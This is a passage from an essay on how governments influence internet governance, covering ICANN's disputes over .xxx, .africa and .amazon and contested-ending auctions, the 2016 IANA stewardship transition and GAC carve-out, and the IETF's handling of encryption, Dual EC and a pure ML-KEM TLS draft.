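The ruling let the Board agree with governments and give their consensus advice substantial weight, but required it to reach its own conclusion. Domaining Africa's *Amazon beats ICANN on Amazon gTLD*, from a site sympathetic to DCA, quotes the central point that such advice "standing alone, cannot supplant the Board's independent and objective decision". Domain Incite's *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal* referred more bluntly to the "groundless objections of a few South American governments". That description is harsh, since a government may have a good reason and not write it down. The panel recommended that ICANN promptly re-evaluate the applications, but BTW Media stresses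 that the panel did not order ICANN to approve them.

The Board found Amazon's proposal acceptable on 15 May 2019, and .amazon entered the root zone in 2020 with safeguards for names that matter to the region.

The advice does seem to have mattered here, because the Board reached the opposite result once it could no longer simply defer to it. ICANN's rules did not treat "Amazon" as a protected geographic name, so Brazil and Peru had no letter of support to withhold. Without the committee's advice, ICANN would probably have approved the applications by 2014. Governments delayed the applications by about five years and obtained safeguards that the company might not otherwise have offered, but they did not block them. The comparison is imperfect because governments remained involved after 2017 and the Board knew their views when it decided.

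### Auctions for contested endings

The fourth dispute was about a general rule. Several companies often apply for the same ending, and in the 2012 round they could settle privately, for instance through an auction in which the winner paid the losers. A company could therefore make money by applying for an ending it did not want and losing the auction. If the rivals did not settle, ICANN held an auction of last resort and kept the proceeds.

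The Board had doubts about private settlements before governments gave any advice on them. In September 2020 it asked the community group writing rules for the next round why the money should go to competing applicants instead of benefiting internet users generally. The group proposed that applicants affirm a "bona fide" intention to run the ending or face unspecified penalties, but it did not recommend a ban. Domain Incite called the result "pretty vague".

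In Washington in June 2023, the GAC asked ICANN to ban or strongly discourage private settlements for money. It also asked ICANN to avoid last-resort auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, because the non-commercial applicant would usually have less money to bid. ICANN commissioned a study from NERA Economic Consulting, which described possible mechanisms, such as an extra fee for settling privately, but recommended none. Domain Incite reported in 2024 that ICANN had told the committee it intended to reject the second request. GAC's *Auctions* (2024) records that the governments gave consensus advice on both issues again in Kigali in June 2024.

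That September the Board decided to ban private settlements in the next round. ICANN (2024) attributed its concern to its own 2020 letter, the governments' advice from Washington, advice from the committee that represents individual users, and comments from others in the community. The governments replied to the Board's plan that December (GAC, 2024). The rules for the 2026 round include the ban but still allow ICANN to hold auctions of last resort.

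Governments therefore got the request that the Board already sympathised with and lost the other. The ban alone would overstate their influence, since the Board had raised the problem nearly three years before they did, but they probably had some effect. The community group had considered the question and declined to recommend a ban, so the Board needed a good reason to overrule it. Formal advice from governments, along with a similar request from users' representatives, provided that reason.

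### Counting how much advice ICANN accepts

ICANN and the GAC publish most of what a researcher would need for a count, but it is difficult to decide what to count. The GAC's register gives each piece of advice a reference number, a delivery date and a note on whether it had consensus, and the Board records its responses in scorecards.

One problem is deciding what counts as a single piece of advice. ICANN approved .xxx in one decision, but the governments' advice about it came in many parts. In its rationale, ICANN concluded that the contract met four requests the governments had made in Wellington, then took up five statements on which it had not reached agreement with them. Treating the dispute as one piece of advice would give a rejection, while counting the nine parts separately would give at least four acceptances, by the Board's own account.

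Advice can also change before the Board answers it. In July 2024 the two sides met to discuss the Board's questions about the advice from Kigali. In a question about financial support for applicants, the Board quoted the governments' comments from the previous September, which had supported a recommendation that did not rank some applicants above others (GAC, 2024). A question like that may persuade governments to narrow a request or explain it better. The count would then record the Board's answer to the revised version.

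The four disputes contain five pieces of advice, which are enough to show how the total can move.

| Advice | ICANN's first answer | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about .xxx | Approved it in 2011 | .xxx exists, under a stricter contract |
| DCA should not get .africa | Accepted in 2013 | ZACR runs .africa |
| Amazon should not get .amazon | Accepted in 2014 | Amazon has .amazon, with safeguards |
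| Ban or discourage private settlements | Banned them in 2024 | The ban applies in the 2026 round |
| Avoid some last-resort auctions | Said it intended to refuse | The auctions remain |

ICANN initially accepted three of the five pieces of advice, and governments got their way on two in the end. If the Board was right that the .xxx letter took no side, both totals go up by one. The acceptance rate could therefore be 40%, 60% or 80%.

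These figures don't measure influence. The .africa advice counts as a success, but DCA would probably have lost without it. ICM accepted new duties partly because of the .xxx advice, which counts as a failure. The five disputed cases also don't show how the Board treats routine advice, much of which it may accept without argument.

### Agreement, precision and time

The Board went ahead with .xxx a day after it met the governments, who had described their divisions in a letter. When no government had formally objected to the committee's advice, the Board accepted it on .africa and .amazon, and eventually banned private settlements. However, ICANN refused the united committee's request about last-resort auctions. Unity still seems to have strongly influenced the Board's first response, even before the 60% rule. It had less influence on the panels' rulings, because the arbitrators were reviewing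 how ICANN had made its decision.

Creative ambiguity makes it easier for governments to agree on advice, but it also lets the Board choose the reading that suits it, as it could with the .xxx letter. Precise advice worked better with the Board, but it did not survive review when it came without reasons. The advice on DCA named a single application, and ICANN had little to say when the arbitrators asked why. The present Bylaws require the GAC to supply a rationale for its advice.

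From the first formal advice to the final result, the disputes over the endings .xxx, .africa and .amazon took five years, about four years and nearly seven years. Much of this time went on the applicants' challenges, and the panels ruled for the applicant in every case. The ban on private settlements took about fifteen months, partly because it was a rule for a future round, so no company had yet paid a fee or lost an ending and had a complaint to take to a panel. Governments that want to change a technical rule will usually do better to advise on it before anyone has applied under it.

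Accepting the advice is the easiest course for a Board under pressure, but then nobody may have examined the decision. If a disappointed applicant complains, governments can reply that they only gave advice, and directors that they only followed it. In the directors' defense, they have no obvious qualification to judge whether Peru's concerns about a name are well founded, and one of the three arbitrators in the .amazon case did not join the ruling against ICANN. But the majority expected directors only to find out the reason for the advice and decide whether it justified a refusal, not to become experts on the region.

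Only the applicant and ICANN were parties to these reviews, so ICANN had to defend the advice alone, and no government had to appear and justify what it had asked for. The panels also ordered ICANN to bear costs of about $408,000 over .africa and $320,000 over .amazon, two cases in which it had done what governments wanted.

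## Stewardship: what the United States held over ICANN and gave up

Until October 2016 the United States could advise ICANN's Board, like every other member of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), and also had stewardship, the oversight of the IANA record-keeping functions under a contract that no other government held. As an adviser it had to persuade the Board, but as steward it could give those functions to a different organisation, and no change to the root zone, the internet's top-level directory, took effect until American officials had authorised it.

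### What the contract allowed

Those officials worked for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. No statute gave them the task. In its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016), NTIA traced the role to a 1997 instruction from President Clinton to privatise the domain name system, and said it was meant to be temporary from the start. ICANN took over staff and resources from the University of Southern California, which had done the record-keeping under a military research contract. In 2000 NTIA gave ICANN a contract without inviting other bids or paying for the service. Three more contracts followed before NTIA opened the work to competition in 2012, and ICANN won.

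NTIA had to authorise each change to the root zone before it took effect. The steps appear in *Department of Commerce—Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the operator of a country's ending wanted to move to new servers, it sent a request to ICANN, which processed it under the agreed policies and passed it to NTIA, with a copy to Verisign, the company that kept the master file. Once NTIA had checked the procedure and authorised the edit, Verisign changed the file and made it available to the operators of the 13 root servers, which tell computers where to find each ending. NTIA could hold up an edit, but it did not propose edits or judge whether they were a good idea. It had no role in address blocks or protocol codes.

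This power had no visible effect on what went into the root zone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, NTIA never refused a change that ICANN sent it. After ICANN approved .xxx in 2011, NTIA allowed the domain into the root zone, although some governments had strongly opposed it.

The contract mattered more for what the United States might do with it than for how the United States used it. The Congressional Research Service describes a "backstop" that reassured internet users that someone could act if ICANN became insolvent, failed at its work or fell under the control of one interest. NTIA could decline to renew the contract and look for another operator. If it had, ICANN would have kept its policy process and its contracts with registries, but it could not have added a new top-level domain without the cooperation of the new IANA contractor.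 ICANN's directors therefore had good reason to avoid a serious dispute with the US government. The Congressional Research Service thought that the United States arguably had more influence over ICANN than other governments did.

It is unclear how well the threat would have worked. GAO pointed out that no government or institution enforces the way the internet works. Network operators use the common root because everyone else does. If NTIA had moved the contract after an obvious failure at ICANN, operators would probably have followed. If it had moved the contract to win an argument about a domain name, some might have looked for another root. The power was therefore better suited to emergencies, which never arose, than to ordinary disputes.

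### Washington's conditions for leaving

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role to the "global multistakeholder community", meaning the companies, engineers, user groups, governments and others who take part in running the internet's shared systems. It asked ICANN to bring them together to write a plan. The plan had to have broad support, strengthen multistakeholder governance, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution".

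NTIA's stated reason was that ICANN had matured enough to finish a privatisation that had begun in the 1990s. There was also outside pressure. In October 2013, many of the internet's technical organisations had called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. The American contract was an obvious obstacle to that. In a July 2014 speech, Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, gave a further reason. He expected the announcement to help prevent other governments from taking over the domain name system. Other governments could fairly ask for a special role as long as the United States had one. *ICA Tells ICANN* (Corwin, 2014) quotes the speech at length in a letter for a trade association of domain owners.

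The condition about governments was probably the most consequential use the United States made of its stewardship. NTIA could extend the contract until 2019, so it could wait if it disliked a proposal. Its staff also took an active part in the discussions through the GAC, and its leaders commented throughout to keep the plan on track, according to Mondaq's *Stewardship Transition Plan for Internet Assigned Numbers Authority Meets Criteria*. The regional address registries' organisation told the drafters of the accountability rules that it would not support a text that NTIA could not accept. The United States thus had a say in the rules as one adviser among many, and then the right to approve or reject the result.

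### What replaced the contract

Each group of IANA's customers wrote a proposal for the part it used, and a coordinating group of 30 people combined the proposals. The address registries and the IETF finished theirs by January 2015. Both proposed to rely on the agreements they already had with ICANN. The registries also proposed a contract with agreed service levels, and the IETF asked ICANN to acknowledge that the tables of protocol codes are in the public domain. Either could take its work to another operator.

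The proposal for names was harder to draft because ICANN kept the records and no outside customer had a contract to rely on. The drafting group, which had 19 members and 115 other participants, missed the January deadline. It debated whether to create a new body to oversee the work or to trust ICANN with it under stronger checks. The group settled on Public Technical Identifiers, the ICANN affiliate that does the work today, with a procedure for replacing the affiliate if it fails. A committee of customers monitors the affiliate's performance.

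Nobody took over NTIA's check on individual root zone changes, because the drafters had decided that it added little to security. They did want someone to approve major changes to how the root zone is run, and gave that job to ICANN's Board, acting on an expert committee's recommendations. Governments received small roles in the new arrangements: one GAC representative on each periodic review team, and the option of sending a liaison to the customer committee.

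CCWG-Accountability, the group behind the 60% rule, proposed the Empowered Community as a separate replacement for the wider threat that the United States could act if ICANN went badly wrong. Its five members are the groups that make policy on generic names, country-code names and addresses, the committee for individual users, and the GAC. Together they can enforce their decisions in a Californian court. Before they can use a power, one member must petition and a second must support the petition. The Board can then try to settle the matter in a public forum, and if that fails, the members have 21 days to decide. Rejecting a budget or recalling the whole Board takes four members in favour, while removing one director, starting an independent review or deciding on a Bylaw takes three. Two objections block any of these actions.

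ICANN sent the complete plan to the US government on 10 March 2016, after more than 600 meetings and calls and 33,000 emails by NTIA's count. NTIA and other federal agencies turned the 2014 conditions into detailed questions and answered them for each proposal. On GAO's recommendation, NTIA also compared the plan with a standard framework for internal controls. It asked outside experts in corporate governance to look for ways ICANN could be captured, and they judged the prospect of a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote". NTIA approved the plan on 9 June, as expected, since it had been steering the drafters for two years.

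### Congress, the courts and 1 October 2016

Many members of Congress feared that other governments would take the place of the United States. In May 2014 the House of Representatives voted 245 to 177 to keep NTIA in its role until GAO had studied the consequences, and 229 to 178 to deny it money to give up that role. Only the funding ban became law, for the 2015 budget year, and Congress renewed it for 2016.

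In June 2015 the House passed a milder bill by 378 votes to 25. It would have given Congress 30 legislative days to examine the final plan and required NTIA to certify that the plan met the conditions NTIA had announced. The large majority suggests that many sceptics could accept a handover if they had time to inspect it. The Senate's version stayed in committee.

Senators Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and James Lankford and Representative Sean Duffy also argued that NTIA had broken the funding ban by preparing "to give the Internet away to foreign governments", according to the Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*. But the ban was on spending money to relinquish the role, and Senate appropriators had told NTIA to review any plan thoroughly and report to them every quarter. The description of the plan was also wrong, since no official of a national government can be a voting director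 of ICANN.

Cruz and three other members asked GAO whether the handover would give away federal property without the consent of Congress. On 12 September GAO answered that the root zone file was probably not government property, because nobody seemed to have an exclusive right to possess or use it. GAO found that the government did own a right to ICANN's continued work under the contract. NTIA had the authority to dispose of that right by ending the contract early, and letting the contract expire would not dispose of it. GAO added that Congress might wish to act if it thought the United States should keep direct oversight. Congress did not extend the funding ban, although a House bill would have done so.

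On Wednesday 28 September, the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. UPI (2016) reported that Judge George Hanks, of the federal court in southern Texas, refused an emergency order that Friday, hours before the deadline. Next TV's *Judge Rejects AG Attempt to Block IANA Transition* (2016) reports that the ruling was a single sentence without reasons, so it gives little indication of the merits of the states' case. Mozilla and several industry groups had told the court that an order would force the government into a contract it no longer wanted.

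The contract and the funding ban both expired that night. The IANA staff continued the same work at the new affiliate. ICANN remained a Californian company, subject to American courts and laws, but the United States no longer had a contract with it for the IANA functions or checked changes to the root zone.

### Stress Test 18 and the price of consensus

While the contract lasted, other governments could treat American stewardship as the main grievance. Once the contract was ending, everybody had to decide how much influence governments as a group should have. The argument over this had started before the drafters met. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (August 2014) would have required two-thirds of the Board's eligible directors to make a final decision against GAC advice, whether or not governments were united behind that advice.

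Corwin objected that the GAC could then switch to majority voting and keep the same protection. He also said the wording did not settle what would happen if most directors, but fewer than two-thirds, wanted to reject the GAC's advice. His letter quoted Milton Mueller, an internet governance professor, who predicted that governments would stop working with the groups that make ICANN policy because their advice would have special status even if they had barely listened to anyone else. Mueller also predicted that companies would lobby the GAC instead and that the policy process for generic names would "atrophy".

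CCWG-Accountability examined the voting problem as Stress Test 18, one of 37 scenarios it used to look for weaknesses in ICANN's rules. With 67 members present, as in Bali, 34 would be enough to change the GAC's procedures and could then give advice that the other 33 opposed. Some members were known to want such a change. Under the old rules, the Board's duty to negotiate covered this advice too. NTIA treated the scenario as a direct test of its condition about governments.

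Recommendation 11, CCWG-Accountability's answer to the stress test, left the GAC free to set its own procedures, including majority voting, but required the Board to negotiate only over advice the GAC reached by consensus. The group reasoned that mandatory talks should resolve differences between ICANN and governments, not differences among governments.

It took several drafts to agree on the details. The votes in this table assume sixteen directors, all eligible.

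| Proposal | Advice that gets special treatment | Votes needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN, August 2014 | All GAC advice | 11 |
| Brazil, 2015 | Consensus, as the GAC chooses to define it | 11 |
| Denmark and other European governments, 2015 | Advice with no objection, and advice with very few objections | 11 if there is no objection, 9 if there are a few |
| Compromise of 24 November 2015 | Broad support without significant objection | 9 |
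| Third draft, 30 November 2015 | No formal objection | 11 |
| Final text, February 2016 | No formal objection | 10 |

Brazil's version and the two that followed it would have let advice keep its special treatment after one country objected, but none won enough support. On 25 November Strickling made a statement about Stress Test 18. The drafters discussed his statement the next day, and Denmark and Keith Drazek, a liaison from the coordinating group, then proposed what became the third draft. It kept the strict definition of consensus that Washington wanted and the two-thirds vote that many governments wanted. Governments had a reasonable argument for two-thirds, because the Board already needed that majority to reject certain policies from the groups for generic and country-code names.

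The GAC could not agree to support or oppose the draft. The generic names group opposed the two-thirds vote. According to NCUC's *Recommendation 11*, its members were considering the whole package, which would also give governments a vote in the Empowered Community. By January 2016 the drafters were deadlocked. Some suggested lowering the threshold to 60%, and others suggested taking away the GAC's vote whenever the community challenged a decision based on the GAC's own advice. Neither change was enough alone, so the drafters combined them in two special meetings in February. The lower threshold meant the Board needed only one fewer vote, so the limit on the GAC's vote probably mattered more to the generic names group.

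In one respect, the final rule is stricter on the Board than the version commenters criticized in 2014. The 2014 text counted only directors eligible to vote, so conflicts of interest would have lowered the number needed to reject advice.

The negotiations also explain why the Board now votes against consensus advice before discussing it with governments. Under the old wording, the Board could approach the GAC when it expected a disagreement, without voting first. CCWG-Accountability recorded a warning in the margin of the third draft that a compulsory vote would force the Board into an adversarial position at the outset, but the final text kept the vote.

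### How the carve-out changes the count

Under the second half of the February deal, known as the GAC carve-out, the GAC cannot vote when the Empowered Community decides whether to challenge a Board action based on the GAC's consensus advice. It can still take part in the discussion. That leaves four voting groups, so the drafters lowered the threshold to three where a rule had required four votes, to avoid requiring unanimity.

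| Power | Usual rule | When the carve-out applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget | Four of five groups support, at most one objects | Three of the other four support, at most one objects |
| Start an independent review | Three of five support, at most one objects | Three of the other four support, at most one objects |
| Recall the whole Board | Four of five support, at most one objects | Three of the other four, but only after an independent review has ruled against the Board |

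Suppose governments advise by consensus that ICANN should pay for a central service to check domain owners' details, and the Board puts the cost into its budget. Registrars who dislike the idea persuade the generic names group to petition against the budget. If the GAC could vote, it would object, and the petition would need the support of all four other groups. The committee for individual users, which might welcome the checks, could then defeat it by abstaining. Under the carve-out, the GAC has no vote, and the petition would succeed with the support of the country-code and address groups even if the users' committee objected. Registrars would have to win over both groups, though, and neither has much to do with generic names.

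The carve-out also matters for powers that need only three votes. When the GAC can vote, objections from the GAC and the users' committee would defeat a request for an independent review, even if the other three groups supported it. Under the carve-out, the GAC's objection does not count, so those three groups can go ahead.

The last row of the table reflects a late complaint from the Board, whose directors did not want three groups to be able to dismiss them all for following governments' advice. After another round of polling, the drafters added the requirement for a ruling before such a dismissal.

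The carve-out applies only to consensus advice. Under ICANN's Bylaws, the GAC keeps its vote if one of its members formally objected to the advice behind the Board's decision. It can therefore help defend a decision based on divided advice, but not one based on consensus advice. There is some logic in this, because the Board had no special duty to follow the divided advice.

### Did governments gain too much or too little?

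Robin Gross, the founder of the advocacy group IP Justice and a voting member of CCWG-Accountability, thought the deal gave governments too much power. In her published dissent, *ICANN Accountability Proposal Enhances Power of Governments Over Internet, Risks IANA Transition*, she argued that a vote in the Empowered Community turned an advisory committee into a decision-maker, even though the GAC had no duty to work openly and had not agreed that it wanted the vote. She noted that commenters had overwhelmingly rejected a higher threshold in 2014. In her view, a few vocal governments had exploited everyone else's hurry to finish. The carve-out was an improvement, but governments could still vote on budgets, directors and the future of the IANA operator.

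Her case is stronger than she made it in one respect, because the carve-out covers only challenges to the Board for following governments' advice. If ten directors rejected consensus advice, the GAC could petition to remove one of them and vote on its own petition. It would still need two other groups to agree, which supports NTIA's answer that governments could never use these powers over the objections of the rest of the community.

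Other dissenters thought that governments had gained too little. CCWG-Accountability reported that some members found the proposal "overly restrictive and discriminatory toward the GAC". The Bylaws partly support that complaint. The Empowered Community cannot start an independent review of a policy unless the group that approved the policy supports the challenge. The generic names group can therefore protect its own policies from review, while the GAC cannot vote on a challenge to its own advice. The Board also no longer has to negotiate with governments over advice that only some of them supported. The usual reply is that the Board defers to the GAC's advice more than to any other committee's, and some dissenters thought the GAC should have to choose between that privilege and a vote.

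The Empowered Community has dealt with fairly routine matters since 2016, which counts against the fear that governments would use it to take control. Its first public forum at an ICANN meeting, in 2017, was about moving responsibility for complaints from one Board committee to another. In November 2024 the Board sent it changes related to ICANN's grant programme, according to the Number Resource Organization. A forum in Seville in June 2026 considered proposals to allow substitutes on the customer committee, which cannot meet unless all four members attend, and to space out some reviews. Approval required support from three groups and no more than one objection, so the GAC could not approve or block the changes alone.

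The community has had less success in opposing the Board. In the transcript of the Seville forum, published by ICANN (2026), Avri Doria, a long-standing participant, mentioned being part of "several unsuccessful appeals" to the Empowered Community. Tripti Sinha, speaking for the Board, said that one of the five groups had petitioned the week before to reject another of the Board's acts. She did not name the group or the act. The changes approved so far were uncontroversial and unrelated to governments' advice, so they are a weak test of Gross's warning and do not test the carve-out at all.

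There is better evidence on Mueller's prediction that governments would bypass the policy process. They do not seem to have abandoned it, and are instead trying to make it move faster. The GAC's 2025 draft advice on bulk registrations and the requests it made in Bali about abuse both concerned rules that the generic names group would write. However, Mueller was criticizing the 2014 version, which would have protected advice that only a majority supported. Recommendation 11 removed much of the incentive he worried about.

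Majority voting could still return through the Empowered Community. In 2017, when the GAC was working out how to take part in that body, Digital Watch reported a suggestion that it decide by simple majority, because its votes there are not advice. If the GAC adopted this rule, 34 of 67 governments present could decide its vote on a budget or a director. The GAC would still be only one of five groups, and objections from two of the others would block it.

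The new round of domain applications could produce the first dispute in which the carve-out matters, if the Board refuses an application based on consensus advice. Even then, the Empowered Community may have little to do, because an applicant can bring its own case against ICANN without anyone's votes, as DotConnectAfrica and Amazon did.

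## Participation without a seat: governments at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no counterpart to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. No IETF body needs ten votes to reject governments' advice, as ICANN's board does, or has to explain the rejection in writing. Civil servants take part as individuals, so their influence depends on the quality of their work and on whether other participants trust them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) knows cryptography as well as anyone, but other participants have reason to distrust it because its job includes reading other people's messages.

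### How a draft becomes a standard

Suppose a ministry wants registries to record whether a registrar has checked a domain owner's details. Registrars send new registrations to registries in a format that the IETF standardised, so the ministry would need a new field in that format. One of its engineers could propose the field in an Internet-Draft, a working text that anybody may post, and ask the responsible working group to adopt it. If the group agreed, it would take control of the text and could overrule the engineer, as it could any other author.

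The group's chairs are supposed to judge rough consensus by asking whether the group has dealt with each objection on its merits, not by counting heads. In RFC 7282, a 2014 guide to the practice in the IETF's numbered Requests for Comments series, Pete Resnick explained that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, while five in favour and a hundred against might be. The ministry could therefore send twenty employees to support its field and still fail because one participant had found a privacy problem that nobody could answer.

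When the chairs think the draft is ready, they hold a last call in the working group and then pass it to an area director, who sits on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). The IESG invites comments from the whole IETF, and volunteers review the draft for security and other problems. The 14 IESG members then ballot. A member who sees a serious defect can hold up the draft until the authors fix the defect or persuade the member.

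Not every RFC is a standard. An Informational RFC describes something without the IETF's endorsement. Protocol codes can similarly be marked "Recommended=N" in their tables, which means the IETF has made no statement about whether they are suitable. In TLS, a developer can get a code by publishing a specification, without the working group's agreement.

A participant who thinks the chairs misjudged consensus complains to them first, then in turn to the area director, the full IESG and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). A complaint that the procedures themselves are unfair can go to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation. All of these appeals stay within the same community, whereas an applicant at ICANN can take its Board to outside arbitrators.

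A nominating committee picks the members of the IESG and the IAB. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as one of the IETF's most distinctive features because its ten voting members are drawn at random from active contributors. Attending three of the past five meetings is one way to qualify. Twenty eligible people can petition to remove a leader, and a second randomly drawn committee can then remove that leader by a three-quarters majority. The random draw makes it hard for a government to count on choosing the leadership. If 200 people volunteered and four of them worked for one ministry, the committee would include at least one of the four about 19% of the time. The rules also allow no more than two committee members from the same employer.

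| Stage | Who decides | What a government employee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | The authors | Write one, or join as co-author |
| Working group | The chairs, judging rough consensus | Argue, test, object, or serve as a chair |
| Review by the whole IETF | The IESG | Comment, review, or serve as an area director |
| Appeal | Area director, IESG, then IAB | Appeal like any other participant |
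| Choosing leaders | The nominating committee | Volunteer for the draw, or stand for a post |

An organisation can address the IETF in its own name only through a liaison statement, a formal letter between standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union can send one, so governments that agreed on a position there could put it to the IETF jointly. The working group would normally reply if asked to, but it would not have to agree. Liaison statements work better for showing that somebody needs a document than for pressing a position. For example, a working group may learn from one that next year's mobile phones depend on a draft.

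### What the IETF told governments in 1996, 2000 and 2014

In the mid-1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and promoted schemes in which a third party would hold a copy of users' keys. Participants at a 1995 IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, agreed to put the best available security into their standards whatever national policies allowed. In August 1996 the IAB and the IESG addressed governments in RFC 1984, opposing export controls, limits on key length, compulsory deposits of keys and bans on encryption. They argued that these measures hurt commerce and privacy and gave law enforcement little benefit. The United States relaxed most of its export controls in 2000, but software companies had lobbied for that for years, so RFC 1984 probably deserves only a small share of the credit. The IETF raised the document to Best Current Practice in 2015, when officials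 were again asking for access to encrypted messages.

American law required telephone companies to make their networks tappable, and calls were starting to move onto the internet. In 1999 IETF participants debated whether their protocols should include features for interception. The IAB and the IESG answered in RFC 2804 (May 2000) that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. They reasoned that wiretapping laws differ from country to country while the protocols have to work everywhere, and that an extra way in makes a protocol more complex and so harder to secure. The two bodies declined to say whether wiretapping was right or wrong, but they wanted anyone who designed an interception method to publish it so that others could look for flaws. Cisco's engineers described theirs in an Informational RFC in 2004.

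In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, about the agency's mass collection of internet traffic. This time no government had asked the IETF for anything. In RFC 7258 (May 2014), Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig classed pervasive monitoring as a technical attack that designers should mitigate where possible. The label applies to criminals and companies as well as states, since a protocol cannot distinguish well-meaning eavesdroppers from others. The policy influenced TLS 1.3, published in 2018, which encrypts more of the opening exchange between two computers than earlier versions did. TLS 1.3 also drops an old method that let anyone who later obtained a website's private key decrypt recorded sessions.

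These refusals did the IETF little harm, because governments could still legislate and had made their demands openly. A state that wants weaker security is more likely to get it if other participants believe the state is helping them.

### Dual EC and NIST's reputation

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four approved ways of generating them, one of which, Dual EC, came from the NSA. Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s*. At each step it multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the result as random output. It then multiplies P by *s* to get the next secret number.

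Whoever chose the points P and Q could have picked them knowing a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, and anyone who knows *d* can predict the generator's output. One block of output gives all but 16 bits of the x-coordinate of the point *s*Q, so an eavesdropper can recover *s*Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities. An eavesdropper who knows *d* can then multiply *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P, which yields the next secret number and all later output. Nobody else can feasibly work out *d* from P and Q, and the standard did not explain where the NSA's points had come from.

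Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in August 2007, but NIST kept Dual EC on its list. In September 2013, after newspapers linked the generator to the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption, NIST advised against using it, and it removed Dual EC from the standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products. The public record does not prove that the NSA kept *d*, but the weakness was usable. In 2012, someone broke into the source code of Juniper Networks' firewalls and replaced Q with a different point, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

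The NSA needed no vote for any of this, because the law required NIST to consult it and NIST had far fewer cryptographers of its own. In 2014 outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The damage extended to the International Organization for Standardization, where national delegations rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2018. Some of the experts who opposed the ciphers cited Dual EC.

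In the late 2000s, at the request of the US Department of Defense, NSA employee Margaret Salter co-wrote an IETF draft that would have let computers send longer random values in TLS. Researchers found in 2014 that these longer values would have made the attack on Dual EC thousands of times faster, because they give an eavesdropper more raw output. The draft expired without becoming an RFC. Open review may have helped stop it, but there was apparently little interest in the idea, and nobody on the mailing list had shown at the time that it was dangerous.

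### An NSA employee as co-chair

In December 2013 Trevor Perrin, a cryptography engineer, asked for Kevin Igoe of the NSA to be removed as co-chair of the Crypto Forum Research Group. The group advises IETF working groups on cryptography and belongs to a sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force. Perrin thought Dragonfly, a method for logging in with a password, was poorly designed, and he objected that Igoe had given the TLS working group the impression that the research group was satisfied with it. He also argued that after Snowden's disclosures the NSA should not hold a position of trust in cryptography.

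In January 2014, Lars Eggert, who chaired the Internet Research Task Force, refused to remove Igoe, an NSA employee, as co-chair of the research group. He answered that a co-chair is a coordinator with little more power over the group's work than any other participant, and that an open organisation should not exclude people because of their employer. The argument about employers is strong, since a rule against NSA staff would be hard to confine to the NSA. The argument about power is weaker, because Perrin had complained about what Igoe told another group on the research group's behalf, which ordinary participants cannot do. By 2015, the group had other chairs.

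### TLS without a classical backup

Before a browser and a website can exchange encrypted data, they use TLS to agree on a shared secret key. The usual method relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it if someone does. In August 2024 NIST standardised a replacement called ML-KEM, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

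A hybrid runs a traditional and a post-quantum key agreement method and combines the results, so an attacker has to break both to read the session. Kwiatkowski's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, which is on the IETF's Standards Track, defines three hybrids. The dispute is about a separate, Informational draft that would describe how to use ML-KEM alone, which the NSA's purchasing rules favour.

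The TLS working group took the draft on in April 2025, and its chairs have since held three last calls.

| Call | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent | The group adopted the draft |
| First last call, ended December 2025 | More wanted to publish as written than took any other position, but many wanted changes | No consensus |
| Second last call, 12 to 27 February 2026 | 22 against, 21 for, by an opponent's count | The draft did not advance |
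| Third last call, 24 June to 8 July 2026 | "Roughly 7/10" in favour among established participants and experts | Rough consensus to publish |

The February count comes from Lee (2026), *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a message urging people to object. Ivezic (2026), *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports the figure of seven in ten. In the third call, more people supported publication than opposed it, but the chairs did not rely on the raw total.

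#### The arguments

Supporters mainly argue that people will use ML-KEM alone whatever the IETF does, since codes and implementations already exist. An area director who reviewed the adoption decision added that without an RFC, the IETF would have no good place to put its warnings. Viktor Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, described the draft as a stable specification for those who choose this option. The draft mentions regulations that require ML-KEM without a second method, and small devices for which every byte counts. The bodies behind the O-RAN and IEEE 802.11 radio standards sent liaison statements in support, and 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, asked for stable references. The chairs cited all three.

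Supporters also argue that a simpler design is more secure, because a hybrid needs more code and more code means more mistakes. They say that for data that has to stay secret for decades, the elliptic-curve half will be worthless once quantum computers arrive.

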